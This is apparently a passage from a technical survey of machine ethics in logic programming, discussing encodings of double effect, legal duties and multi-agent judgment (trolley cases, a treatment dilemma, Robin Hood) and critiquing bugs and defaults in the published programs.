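Pereira and Saptawijaya later avoided the labels in another way. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, they test whether a harm E is a means to a goal G with a sentence of the form "If not E had been true, then not G would have been true." If the sentence is valid, the harm was necessary for the goal and the act is impermissible. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect and the act is permissible.

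Saptawijaya and Pereira's system QUALM can evaluate such sentences. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, they illustrate this with a loop case on a foggy day, when the agent can see only part of the side track and assumes it is straight.

```
run_sidetrack(T)    <- divert(T).
hit(T,M)            <- run_sidetrack(T), on_sidetrack(M).
save_from(T)        <- sidetrack(straight), run_sidetrack(T).
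save_from(T)        <- sidetrack(loop), hit(T,M), heavy_enough(M).
sidetrack(straight) <- foggy.
sidetrack(loop)     <- not foggy.
on_sidetrack(man).   heavy_enough(man).   foggy.
```

The agent diverts the trolley, which hits the man, and the five are safe. A three-step procedure adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl checks the counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved".

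1. *Abduction.* Find a hypothesis that explains what happened, here `divert(trolley)`, and add it to the program.
2. *Action.* Force `hit(trolley, man)` to be false and leave everything else as it is.
3. *Prediction.* Check whether `save_from(trolley)` still holds.

In the fog, the five would survive even without the collision, because on a straight track the third rule requires only that the trolley leave the main line. The man's death is therefore a side effect, and the diversion is permissible. When the fog lifts, the agent replaces `foggy` with `not foggy`. The five can now be saved only under the fourth rule, which requires the trolley to hit somebody heavy. Without the collision they die, so the man's death is a means of saving them, and the diversion is impermissible under the doctrine of double effect. The agent can still defend its earlier act, which was permissible given what it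 knew at the time.

This answers the central part of Berreby and colleagues' criticism. No rule contains the word "intentional" or a substitute for it, and changing one non-moral fact about the track reverses the verdict. The programmer still has to write causal rules for each story and specify which effect is the harm and which is the goal. But these rules are easier to check than a moral label, because two people who disagree about double effect could agree on whether a looping track leads back to the five people.

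The test has its own weakness, because a harm can be the means to a goal without being necessary for it. Berreby and colleagues describe Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Her throw shatters the bottle, but it would have shattered anyway. The loop program has the same trouble if two heavy men stand on the side track and either would be enough to stop the trolley. If the collision with one man is removed, the other man still stops the trolley and the five survive. Removing the collisions one at a time therefore classifies both deaths as side effects, so adding a victim makes an impermissible act permissible. The procedure allows a counterfactual that removes both collisions at once, which gives the right answer, but the programmer has to know which harms to combine.

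Saptawijaya and Pereira's example for triple effect seems to have this problem. The man on the loop is now too light to stop the trolley, so the agent also pushes a heavy cart off a bridge onto the side track. Unknown to the agent, a heavy man is inside the cart, and the trolley kills him. They report that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit this man, so double effect forbids the act, while triple effect permits it because the agent pushed the cart, not the man. Under the rules they print, though, the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself. The five would have survived without the trolley hitting the man, so the double-effect test should already permit the act.

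The triple-effect test in this example asks whether the man would have escaped if the agent had not pushed *him*. He would not, because pushing the cart was enough to put him on the track. But this is equally true of an agent who watched him climb in and chose the cart for that reason. The test examines what caused what, whereas both doctrines concern what the agent intended. (Another of the group's programs does treat intention as a matter of evidence. It has jurors decide whether somebody on a footbridge shoved a man deliberately, given reports on whether the suspect was running and whether the bridge was slippery, with a threshold of 0.95 for a guilty verdict.)

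### Wright's rightful machines

Wright thinks a self-driving car should not apply double effect. The thesis *Rightful Machines* discusses an online experiment in which millions of people said what a car with failed brakes should do. Most would sacrifice one person for five, but most would also spare the rich before the poor and the fit before the overweight. Wright considers such preferences and any contested ethical doctrine irrelevant, and argues that machines should follow duties of right.

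A duty of right is one that a public authority may legitimately enforce, such as the duty not to kill or to honour a contract. It concerns outward conduct, so a machine can comply without having motives. Ethical duties also concern the reasons for acting, which nobody can enforce. Following Kant, Wright holds that no individual has the authority to settle what people owe each other when their rights are in dispute. Public law exists to settle such disputes and takes priority over private moral judgement. A car that imposed its manufacturer's ethics on other road users would wrong them even if the ethics were good.

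This gives a simple answer to the footbridge case. The heavy man has a legal right not to be pushed to his death, while in most American states Ian has no legal duty to rescue the five. Wright contrasts this with Foot's original case, where the trolley's driver is at the controls. A driver has a prior duty to operate the vehicle safely, so staying on course can count as killing the five, and the law then forbids both options. Wright considers the bystander's case unclear because the story doesn't establish whether someone who happens to control the switch has a driver's duties.

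Kant denied that duties can conflict, since a person cannot be bound to do two opposite things. Wright reads this as a demand on legislators rather than a description of the law. A town can easily put up a stop sign in front of a military base where another law forbids stopping. Each law is then a ground for an obligation, and the state has to decide which gives way before it can fairly punish anyone. Wright uses ASP to bring such conflicts into the open. The main rules, in which D stands for any deed, are these:

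```
ob(-kill(D)) :- murder(D), not qual(r1(D)).
qual(r1(D))  :- act(D), not ob(-kill(D)).
pe(kill(D))  :- necessity(D), not qual(r2(D)).
qual(r2(D))  :- act(D), not pe(kill(D)).
murder(D)    :- malice(I), kill(D), person(P).
:- ob(D), ob(-D).
```

`ob` means obligatory and `pe` means permissible. The first rule forbids a killing that meets the legal definition of murder, unless a court or legislature has qualified the rule for that act. The second allows such a qualification whenever the prohibition does not hold. Like the rules for entering the bedroom or staying out, this pair makes the solver try both possibilities. The next two rules do the same for the defence of necessity, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater evil. Further rules define necessity, translate between obligation and permission, and reject any answer set without a ruling.

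For the footbridge the program has one answer set, which forbids the push. For the driver it has three.

| Answer set | Turning, which kills one | Staying on course, which kills five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | permitted by necessity | forbidden |
| 3 | no ruling | forbidden |

Wright (2019), in *Answer Set Programming Rightful Machines*, describes the method as listing all reasonable rulings, without choosing between them, so that institutions can make the choice explicitly. Courts have traditionally refused the necessity defence in homicide cases, but Wisconsin reduces murder to manslaughter when the defence succeeds, and the commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute, would generally allow it. Because the law is unsettled, Wright concludes that a public authority has to resolve the driver's dilemma.

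The list of answer sets is incomplete, however. All three forbid staying on course, although under Wright's argument a legislature is free to decide the other way. The solver can suspend the prohibition only for something that counts as an act, and under Wright's rules an inaction counts as an act only if there is a prior duty. The driver's prior duty is central to Wright's analysis, but it is missing from the printed program. Adding a fact such as `prior_duty(drive_safely)` could allow the solver to suspend the prohibition on staying on course too, and one of the resulting answer sets would forbid only turning. A separate problem is that the first answer set forbids everything the driver can do. The solver accepts it as consistent because no constraint requires the driver to either turn or stay on course.

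Wright also complains that Pereira and Saptawijaya tailored their encodings to produce the verdicts they wanted, but the same is largely true of Wright's own programs. Apart from the names, the facts for the footbridge and the driver differ in only one way that affects the result. The driver's program contains `kill(maintain)`, and the footbridge program has no matching `kill(let_five_die)`. Adding that fact turns the footbridge into a dilemma with three answer sets as well. Wright's programmer decides which inactions are killings, just as ACORDA's programmer decided which killings are intentional. Wright's thesis gives a legal argument for each classification, but the program contains only the conclusions.

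### When the law runs out

Wright's example shows how far law can be separated from ethics. Five people are crossing an interstate highway illegally, and a self-driving car can avoid them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. In a state with strict liability, the manufacturer pays for deaths regardless of fault, so it will program the car to swerve, since one death costs less than five. In a state where contributory negligence bars compensation, the manufacturer owes nothing for the five, so it will program the car to drive on and kill them. Wright accepts both results as lawful and expects ethics to play hardly any part in them.

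But a rule about who pays after a crash doesn't impose a duty to hit anyone. In the second state, the law leaves the choice open and the manufacturer has made it based on its own costs. This illustrates the strongest objection to Wright's proposal. A machine can follow settled law, as in the footbridge case, but when the law is unsettled, as in the driver's case, the solver returns several rulings and the car still has to act within a second or so. Choosing an answer set then requires some further standard, and if that standard isn't ethical, it will probably be commercial or an accident of the code.

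Wright's best reply is that a legislature can settle such dilemmas in advance, perhaps by granting the driver or the machine limited discretion, and that a statute has an authority that surveys and company ethics teams lack. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't tell legislators what to enact, and the cars are on the road in the meantime. Wright allows that an "explicitly ethical system of governance" might play a role when a machine meets an unresolved conflict in the law. By Wright's own account, the driver's dilemma that Foot began with is such a conflict, so ethics may have to decide it until a legislature acts.

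## Choosing a medical treatment under eight moral principles

A doctor has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease and wants to know which are permissible to give. Their effects on a group of 100 patients are known in advance.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

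Gamma cures only 20 patients directly. The other 30 recover because they receive organs from the 30 it kills.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) applied eight moral principles to this case in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. They had criticized Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs for labelling each killing as intentional or not, and for requiring a new program for every dilemma. In their framework, the programmer describes the treatments once, in non-moral terms, and can then replace the ethical theory without rewriting that description.

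### From an act to its consequences

The framework consists of four models, and each passes its conclusions on to those after it:

1. The action model works out what happens after each act.
2. The causal model works out which events the act caused.
3. The model of the Good rates events as good or bad.
4. The model of the Right classifies each act as permissible or impermissible.

The action model is a version of the event calculus, which describes a changing world in terms of events, such as giving a treatment, and fluents, which are properties that can be true at one time and false at another. The programmer lists what each event brings about (`effect`) and what must be true for it to happen (`prec`, for precondition). Slightly shortened, these are the lines behind Gamma's transplants:

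```
effect(give(gamma), negImpact(30,group(gamma))).
prec(negImpact(X,G), kill(X,G)).
effect(kill(X,group(gamma)), posImpact(X,group(gamma))).
prec(posImpact(X,G), cure(X,G)).
```

Gamma has a negative impact on 30 people, which kills them. Their deaths have a positive impact on 30 others, which cures them. The doctor decides whether `give` happens, while `kill` and `cure` are automatic events that occur as soon as their preconditions hold.

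General rules then compute a timeline. Two of them, with the variable names spelled out, settle whether a fluent is true at time T in a given simulation:

```
holds(Sim,Fluent,T) :- initiates(Sim,Event,Fluent,T-1), time(T).
holds(Sim,Fluent,T) :- holds(Sim,Fluent,T-1),
                       not clipped(Sim,Fluent,T-1),
                       not nonInertial(Fluent), time(T).
```

A fluent is true if an event has just made it true. It then stays true until an event ends it (`clipped`), unless it is one of the fluents that last only a moment, as the impacts do. Because of the condition `not clipped`, the programmer doesn't have to list everything that an event leaves unchanged. Gamma's timeline looks like this:

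| Time | Impacts that hold | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the doctor gives Gamma |
| 1 | positive on 20, negative on 30, none on 20 | 20 cures, 30 deaths, 20 patients unchanged |
| 2 | positive on 30 | 30 more cures |

The causal model reads causes off the timeline:

```
cons(Sim,Event,T,Fluent) :- occurs(Sim,Event,T),
              effect(Event,Fluent), holds(Sim,Fluent,T+1).
cons(Sim,Fluent,T,Event) :- occurs(Sim,Event,T),
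              prec(Fluent,Event), holds(Sim,Fluent,T).
```

A fluent is a consequence of an event that brought it about, and an event is a consequence of a fluent that was one of its preconditions. A third rule joins these links into chains. One chain runs from giving Gamma through the 30 deaths to the last 30 cures, so the program can derive that the deaths led to cures. These rules don't depend on what would have happened otherwise, so Suzy's throw is a cause of the broken bottle under them, but not under the counterfactual test.

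The program simulates each treatment separately and puts all three simulations in a single answer set so that rules can compare them. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (revised version, 2018), found that running the models one after another took 1.8 seconds, while running them all at once took 14 seconds. Running them in sequence leaves later rules with far fewer ground instances, because the solver has already determined which events occurred.

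### The verdicts

The doctor starts with one value, helpfulness. Curing a patient counts as helpful, killing one counts as the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. To score an event, the program multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for those people and a weight for the value. The weights could make children count for more than adults, but here they are all 1. The scores of the events that each treatment causes add up to 15 − 20 = −5 for Alpha, 30 − 25 = 5 for Beta and 20 + 30 − 30 = 20 for Gamma.

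In the following table, "yes" means that the treatment is permissible.

| Principle | Forbids an act if | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another act's worst | yes | no | no |
| Benefits against costs | its score is negative | no | yes | yes |
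| Act utilitarianism | another act has a higher score | no | no | yes |
| Rule utilitarianism | all acts under the same rule have a negative total | yes | yes | yes |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | no | no | no |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it affects people in a way that is not its aim | no | no | no |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, a bad effect leads to a good one, or its score is negative | no | yes | no |

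Each treatment is the only permissible one under some principle. Alpha has the least bad consequence, since it kills the fewest people, and Gamma has the highest score. Only Beta satisfies the doctrine of double effect, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma cures people by means of other people's deaths.

Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha because the doctor classifies all three treatments under one rule, that of giving "uncertain cures", which has a total of −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. Alpha would be impermissible under a rule of its own. The 2018 version separates it from the others by whether the drugs were tested on animals, and Alpha becomes impermissible although its effects on patients are the same.

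The least-bad principle depends just as much on how the case is described. In 2018 Berreby and colleagues divided the 100 patients into 20 groups of five, so that each killing became an event with five victims. The worst single event was then equally bad under every treatment, and the principle permitted all three. They added a variant that sums the deaths first, which again permits only Alpha.

The revised framework can also handle the trolley problem, where the agent acts to prevent an event. One event prevents another if it removes one of the second event's preconditions, the remaining preconditions all hold at some later time, and the second event never occurs. In this version of the problem, five people are on the main track, two are on the side track and one is on the bridge. Pushing the person off the bridge scores 5 − 1 = 4 and throwing the switch scores 5 − 2 = 3, so act utilitarianism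 permits only the push. Double effect permits only the switch.

### From helpfulness to a right to life

To show that the model of the Good can be replaced separately, Berreby and colleagues replaced helpfulness with a right to life in the 2017 program.

```
bad(Event,N,Right)  :- effect(Event,involves(N)),
                       effect(Event,neg(Right)), right(Right).
good(Event,N,Right) :- effect(Event,involves(N)),
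                       not effect(Event,neg(Right)), right(Right).
```

An event involving N people is bad with respect to a right if it violates that right, and good if it does not. The outcome for patients whom the treatment leaves unchanged now counts as good, because nobody has violated their right to life.

| Treatment | Cured | Unchanged | Killed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | +15 | +65 | −20 | 60 |
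| Beta | +30 | +45 | −25 | 50 |
| Gamma | +50 | +20 | −30 | 40 |

The order reverses, and act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha. Alpha also becomes permissible under benefits against costs and under double effect, because its score is no longer negative. The verdicts of the other principles do not change.

These scores depend only on how many patients a treatment kills, not on how many it cures. A treatment that kills k of the 100 patients scores (100 − k) − k = 100 − 2k. A perfect cure and a sugar pill that left everybody ill would therefore both score 100. If the doctor had the sugar pill as a fourth option, it would be the only permissible one under act utilitarianism.

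The fault lies in the `not` of the second rule, which makes any event count as good if it involves people and doesn't violate the right. Berreby and colleagues corrected this in 2018 by counting an event as good only if it restores what a right protects or prevents a violation. Under the new rules, a right to life alone would give the treatments values of −20, −25 and −30, because none of them brings anyone back to life. Adding a right to health would return the values to −5, 5 and 20, because a cure restores health.

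In 2018 they also tried a second value, respect for the dead, which each transplant violates. Gamma's 30 transplants lower its score from 20 to −10, so Beta is the choice under act utilitarianism.

Berreby and colleagues wanted to shift moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. The causal model does part of this reasoning, so the programmer doesn't have to specify that Gamma uses deaths as a means. But the programmer still chose between helpfulness and a right to life, and that choice reversed the ranking.

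### Testing the Kantian rule

Kant's formula of the end in itself forbids treating people merely as means. The 2017 program represents it as follows, with `imp` for impermissible and `per` for permissible:

```
imp(kant,Act) :- act(Act), cons(Sim,Act,T,Event),
                 effect(Event,involves(N)), not aim(Act,Event).
per(kant,Act) :- act(Act), not imp(kant,Act).
```

Under this rule, an act is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and is not the aim of the act. Suppose a doctor, whose aim is to cure, gives patients a new drug that cures 99 of them, leaves one unchanged and harms nobody. Leaving a patient unchanged is an event that involves a person and is not the doctor's aim, so giving the drug is impermissible, even though the doctor has not used that patient as a means to anything.

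The rule also permits acts it should forbid. If a poisoner gives all 100 patients a lethal drug with the aim of killing them, the only event that involves people is the one the poisoner wants, so the rule permits the poisoning.

The 2018 version counts only harmful events as involving people, which resolves the problem of the uncured patient. It doesn't forbid the poisoner's act, and it still forbids Beta, whose deaths are side effects that contribute to no cure. The program's double-effect rule already includes a better test for means, which checks whether a bad event leads to a good one. A Kantian rule with that condition would forbid Gamma and permit Alpha and Beta, though it would need a further rule against the poisoner's act. Berreby and colleagues present their encodings as one possible translation among many, and in 2018 they called this definition of involvement a first approximation.

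In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), Limarga, Song and colleagues objected that most work in the field, including this framework, bases its encodings on the intuitions of whoever writes them. They proposed stating the properties a principle ought to have and proving whether an encoding has them. For example, two plans with the same outcome should get the same verdict, and a verdict shouldn't depend on which alternatives are available. They tested five consequentialist principles against 15 properties.

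Such proofs can expose a mistranslation, but an encoding may have the right properties and still give absurd verdicts. Limarga and colleagues restate the principle of benefits against costs as a requirement that a plan leave things better than they were at the start, and prove that their encoding has the properties they consider distinctive of this principle. In their example, a robot finds a burning building full of employees who will be injured if they stay. When the robot measures goodness by the number of uninjured employees, the principle permits no plan, not even evacuating everyone, because nobody was injured at the start and a complete rescue is therefore no improvement.

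### Permissible unless shown otherwise

The double-effect rules contain a different kind of mistake. The program permits an act under this doctrine unless one of three rules, `dde1`, `dde2` and `dde3`, forbids it. The third depends on these two lines, as printed in 2017:

```
imp(benCosts,A) :- weightAct(A,N), number(N), N<0.
imp(dde3,A)     :- imp(benefitsCosts,A).
```

`dde1` forbids acts that are bad in themselves, and `dde2` forbids producing a good effect by means of a bad one. `dde3` is supposed to forbid acts whose harm outweighs their benefit, by reusing the principle of benefits against costs. However, that principle is named `benCosts` in the first line and `benefitsCosts` in the second. No rule concludes `imp(benefitsCosts,A)`, so `dde3` never applies.

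Giving Alpha is not bad in itself, and its deaths are not a means to its cures. It should fail only because it kills five more people than it cures. With `dde3` out of action, the program has no objection left, and Alpha becomes permissible by default. The published table has it as impermissible, so the program that Berreby and colleagues ran must have used matching names. (Under the right to life the slip changes nothing, since Alpha's score of 60 passes anyway.)

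The 2018 revision renames the principle `benC` but doesn't fix the mistake, because the double-effect rule still refers to `benefitsCosts`. Two other names in the 2018 listing don't match either. The program declares a value called `respectTDead`, but the transplants violate `respectDead`, so as printed Gamma loses no points for them and passes benefits against costs. The rule that sets each group's weight derives `t_weight`, but the scoring rules use `t_Weight`. ASP is case-sensitive, so no event would receive a score, all three treatments would tie at zero, and every principle that relies on scores would permit all of them.

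All of these slips lead to permissions. The program forbids an act only if it can derive `imp` through a chain of rules linking the act to its effects and their scores. If any link is missing, it can't derive `imp`, so `not imp` holds and the program permits the act. ASP programs don't have to declare names, so one with a misspelled name is still valid and still returns an answer set.

Missing facts have the same effect as misspelled names. Suppose the doctor adds an untested drug called Delta, so the program contains no effects for it. In the program, Delta then has no bad consequences, kills nobody, involves nobody and scores 0. Seven of the eight principles permit it, and act utilitarianism rejects it only because Gamma scores higher. The code of conduct and the Kantian rule forbid all three known treatments, so under either one Delta is the only treatment the doctor may give.

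A programmer can reverse the default for some conditions by requiring evidence that an act passes:

```
per(benCosts,A) :- weightAct(A,N), N>=0.
per(dde,A)      :- act(A), not imp(dde1,A),
                   not imp(dde2,A), per(benCosts,A).
```

A misspelling in the last condition would now make every treatment impermissible, including Beta. This mistake is safer in a program that hands out experimental drugs, and somebody would probably notice it. But patients may suffer if the doctor does nothing, and Delta would still pass with its score of 0. The programmer also can't remove every `not`, because the program has to treat its list of causes as complete to establish that no death is a means to a cure.

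### What the agent knows

The treatment program cannot distinguish a drug known to be harmless from one that nobody has tested. A research group at the University of New South Wales and Macquarie University has developed ASP models that can represent the difference. In 2020 the group published a model of consequentialist and duty-based ethics that uses the situation calculus, an older formalism for reasoning about change. A situation is a starting point plus the actions performed since, and `do(a,s)` is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. The event calculus above needed a separate timeline for each treatment. In the situation calculus, the treatments are branches from a common starting point, and a plan is a path along the branches.

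A year later, *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, by Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, added the agent's knowledge to the approach. Their formalism relates the actual situation to every situation the agent considers possible, and the agent knows something if it is true in all of them. A doctor with no data on Delta would then consider it possible that the drug cures and possible that it kills, and so would not know that it is safe.

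The example is a self-driving car that cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It can go straight on and kill this person, or swerve left into a side road where, unknown to the car, two other pedestrians are crossing. Its third option is to sense what is on the left. Until it does, the side road could be empty as far as the car knows, so swerving may look like the way to save everyone. Sensing rules out the situations in which the road is empty, and the car then knows that swerving would kill two people and going straight would kill one.

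Pagnucco and colleagues define consequentialist ethics in two ways. One judges a plan by its final outcome, and the other considers all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal. Under duty-based ethics, the agent must follow the duties it knows it has, and these take priority over comparing outcomes.

Sensing first is better in this example because it has no drawbacks. A real car that looks left has less time to swerve, and a doctor who runs a trial of Delta leaves patients ill during the trial, so the programmer would have to include the delay among the consequences. The programmer also supplies the situations the agent initially considers possible. If none of these has a pedestrian in the side road, the car treats the road as empty and has no reason to look.

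## Agents that judge their own conduct and that of others

The trolley and treatment programs evaluate the options of a single agent. Self-driving cars and trading programs also have to deal with other agents, and *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that nobody can guarantee that those agents have the same ethical preferences or consider ethics at all. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) wrote an ASP program in which an agent judges others by the procedure it uses to choose its own actions.

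### How Robin Hood decides

The procedure has four stages, which Cointe and colleagues illustrate with Robin Hood. He can give to people, steal from them, tax them, court them or wait.

The first stage, awareness, produces the agent's beliefs and desires from the state of the world. In the example, the programmer writes them in directly, as in these lines (with longer variable names than the original, here and below):

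```
poor(paul).  rich(prince_john).  -poor(robin_hood).
desirableAction(robin_hood,robin_hood,steal,Person) :-
        agent(Person), rich(Person).
desirableAction(robin_hood,robin_hood,court,marian).
```

Robin Hood desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. (The first argument of `desirableAction` is the person who has the desire, and the second is the person who would act.)

The evaluation stage then works out which actions are desirable and which are possible. For example, giving is possible for anyone who is not poor. An action is also desirable if it leads to a state the agent desires. Prince John desires to be rich, so he finds any gift to himself desirable.

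Next comes the moral stage, which uses values and moral rules.

```
generous(Giver,give,Receiver) :-
        agent(Giver), agent(Receiver), Giver != Receiver.
moral(robin_hood,Agent,Act,Other) :-
        action(Act), poor(Other), generous(Agent,Act,Other).
```

The first rule defines giving as generous. The second is Robin Hood's own rule that generosity to the poor is moral. Because the rules are separate, another agent can agree with him about what generosity is and disagree about when it is good. The program classifies giving to Paul as moral, taxing him as immoral, and stealing from Prince John as neither.

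In the last stage, ethical principles combine these results, and Robin Hood ranks the principles. Every principle requires the action to be possible. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains the abbreviated names.

| Rank | Principle | Further requirements | Actions that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `perfAct` | moral and desired, not immoral or undesirable | none |
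| 2 | `dutNR` | moral but not desired, not immoral | give to Paul |
| 3 | `desNR` | desired, not immoral | steal from Prince John or Peter, court Marian |
| 4 | `dutFst` | moral, not immoral | give to Paul |
| 5 | `nR` | not undesirable, not immoral | all eleven listed actions |
| 6 | `desFst` | desired | steal from Prince John or Peter, court Marian |

The program finds the highest-ranked principle that any action satisfies and counts every action that satisfies it as rightful. Here that principle is `dutNR`, so Robin Hood should give to Paul. If nobody were poor, no action would be moral, and the program would use `desNR` instead. Robbing the rich would then be rightful, even though nobody poor could benefit.

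This method can leave ties. Cointe and colleagues also discuss the murderer at the door, and in their version the host can refuse to answer, although the murderer threatens to kill him for it. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy the host's top principle, double effect. Refusing also satisfies the next principle, which forbids breaking any moral rule, so they conclude that the host should refuse. But the rule in the Robin Hood program does not use lower-ranked principles to break ties, so it would approve both actions.

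*Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) prints a different rule, which gives a worse result. Under this rule, a higher principle overrides a lower one only if some action satisfies the higher and fails the lower. No listed action fails `nR`, so no higher principle can override it, and all eleven of Robin Hood's actions would be rightful.

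### Judging Little John

Little John has given money to Peter, which the program records as `done(little_john,give,peter)`. Robin Hood knows nothing else about him, so he makes what Cointe and colleagues call a blind judgment:

```
blindJudgment(Judge,ethical,Other) :-
        ethicalJudgment(_,Judge,Act,Target),
        done(Other,Act,Target), Judge != Other.
blindJudgment(Judge,unethical,Other) :-
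        agent(Judge), agent(Other), Judge != Other,
        done(Other,_,_), not blindJudgment(Judge,ethical,Other).
```

The judge finds another agent ethical if that agent did something that would be rightful for the judge, and unethical otherwise. Robin Hood believes that Peter is rich and that only Paul is poor, so he judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin Hood repeats the judgment using Little John's beliefs instead of his own, he finds Little John ethical.

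A judge can borrow more than beliefs. Whatever it doesn't know about the other agent, it fills in from itself.

| Kind of judgment | Taken from the judged agent | Filled in by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | the action only | everything else |
| Situation known | beliefs, desires and available actions | values, moral rules, principles and their ranking |
| Values known | values, moral rules and available actions | principles and their ranking, and the situation if unknown |
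| Principles known | principles and their ranking | values and moral rules, or the situation, if unknown |
| Fully informed | all of these | nothing |

In a blind judgment, the judge has to assume that the other agent sees the same situation and has the same options and ethics. This can be unfair. Only one action is rightful for Robin Hood, so he would condemn Little John for waiting, even if Little John were too poor to give anything. Calling an agent unethical then means little more than that the judge would have acted differently. The rules can also be too lenient, because one rightful action is enough for a good verdict. If Little John gave to Paul and then robbed him, Robin Hood would judge him ethical because of the gift.

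Knowing the other agent's situation prevents mistakes like the one about Peter, but the judge still assumes its own values and principles are the right standard. Knowing the other's values is useful when agents have different duties. A patient's software could judge a doctor by the medical code without being bound by that code. If the judge knows only the other's principles, it can check whether both agents would reconcile desires and morals in the same way.

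A judge with full information about another agent can reproduce that agent's whole decision. In 2017 Cointe and colleagues recommended this for checking whether an agent follows the ethics it has publicly declared. The check can expose hypocrisy, but it does not test whether the declared ethics is good. For example, a sheriff whose moral rules praised taxing the poor could pass the check by taxing Paul, who is poor. Robin Hood, as the judge, would have to compare this verdict with the one from his own values to see the problem.

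Every kind of judgment assumes that the agents use the same names for values and the same scale of moral verdicts. Cointe and colleagues also do not explain how a judge learns what another agent believes. If the judge has to ask, Little John could excuse a gift to his rich friend Peter by claiming he thought Peter was poor.

In a follow-up, *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent uses such judgments to build an image of another agent's ethics, then computes from it how far to trust that agent as a partner. Judges can also train other agents. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a framework in which a learning agent gets its rewards from a set of judges, one for each moral value. A programmer can add or remove a judge without changing the rest, but because each value has only one judge, the agent never gets a second opinion about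 it.

### Verdicts without degrees

The 2017 article tests the procedure as a way of making decisions in a simulated stock market. The simulation is written in an agent programming language instead of ASP. Ten ethical agents traded four stocks alongside ten agents without ethics and fifty that placed random orders. Over ten simulations of 30 minutes, the ethical agents made about half of their trades in Legrand, a company with an environmental label, and none in the electricity company EDF.

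Because EDF produces nuclear power, the agents' values count trading its shares as good for fighting climate change and bad for promoting renewable energy, so the trade is both moral and immoral. The principles printed in the article reject any action that is immoral in any respect, however large the climate benefit may be. The ban covers selling as well as buying, so an environmentalist agent that received EDF shares at the start could not sell them.

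Cointe and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that desires, capabilities and rightfulness have no degrees in their model, and Dyoub and colleagues repeated the point in 2020. The lack of degrees matters even more for judging others than for choosing an action. Robin Hood's blind judgment of Little John is the same whether Little John gives to the wrong person or robs Paul, though only one of these is a good reason to stop working with him. The scores in Berreby and colleagues' treatment program could supply degrees, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and two agents with different weights would need to know each other's before they could compare judgments.

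### Rules about the agent's own rules

*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) considers agents that learn new rules and form new goals after deployment, so no test beforehand can cover everything they will do. Costantini proposes that such agents check themselves while they run. She implemented this in DALI, an agent language based on Prolog.

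One kind of check consists of metarules, which are rules about the agent's other rules.

```
solve(execute_action'(Act')) :-
        present_context(Context), agent_role(Role),
        allowed(Context,Role,Act'), ethical(Context,Role,Act').
solve_not(execute_action'(Act')) :-
        present_context(Context), ethical_exception(Context,Act').
```

The primes mark names, which allow a rule to refer to an action without performing it. Before the agent acts, DALI looks for metarules that apply. With these two metarules, the action goes ahead only if `solve` succeeds and `solve_not` does not. Whether an action is allowed can therefore depend on the context. In Costantini's example, a player in a video game may shoot a criminal unless small children are watching. In real life, a police officer may shoot a criminal only in extreme cases, while an ordinary citizen may call the police or put up a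 defence.

The metarules filter an agent's decisions before it acts on them, as other researchers have done with the moves of a program that plays Pac-Man. They are neutral between ethical theories because Costantini leaves the user to define the predicate `ethical`. A programmer can write the defining rules by hand or have an ILP system learn them, as she and two colleagues proposed for monitoring chatbots. If no metarule applies to an action, the agent performs it unchecked.

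### A condition on the water supply

Some harms build up over many actions that are each harmless, such as using up a limited supply of water. For these, Costantini adds temporal conditions, which the agent tests at regular intervals. This one protects a resource r:

```
supply_P+(r,_s) : N(quantity(r,V), V < th)
                  ::: consume_A+(r,Q)
                  ÷ block(consume_A(r,Q))
```

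The part before the colon sets when the condition applies, here after any number of past deliveries of r (`P` means past, and the plus sign means repetition). `N` means "never", so the quantity V must never be below the threshold `th`. The part after `:::` lists what may happen in the meantime without changing this requirement, here any number of acts of consumption. The last line is the reaction, in which the agent blocks further consumption if a test finds that V is below the threshold. A milder version allows only small withdrawals once the level gets close to the threshold.

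Suppose an agent manages a water tank with a threshold of 100 litres and tests the level every ten minutes. The tank passes the test at 101 litres, but if the agent then draws 20 litres a minute, the tank is empty about five minutes later, before the next test. To close this gap, Costantini recommends testing more often or raising the threshold. If the agent can draw at most c litres a minute, the tests are k minutes apart and the level must never fall below m litres, then the threshold has to be at least m + ck. To keep this tank from falling below 100 litres, the threshold has to be at least 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 litres.

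With this margin, the check guarantees the minimum if the tests run on time, the gauge is accurate and the block works. It can't stop a leak, because the agent blocks only consumption. The guarantee holds for any sequence of deliveries and withdrawals, so nobody has to predict them before deployment. This is the main advantage over testing in advance.

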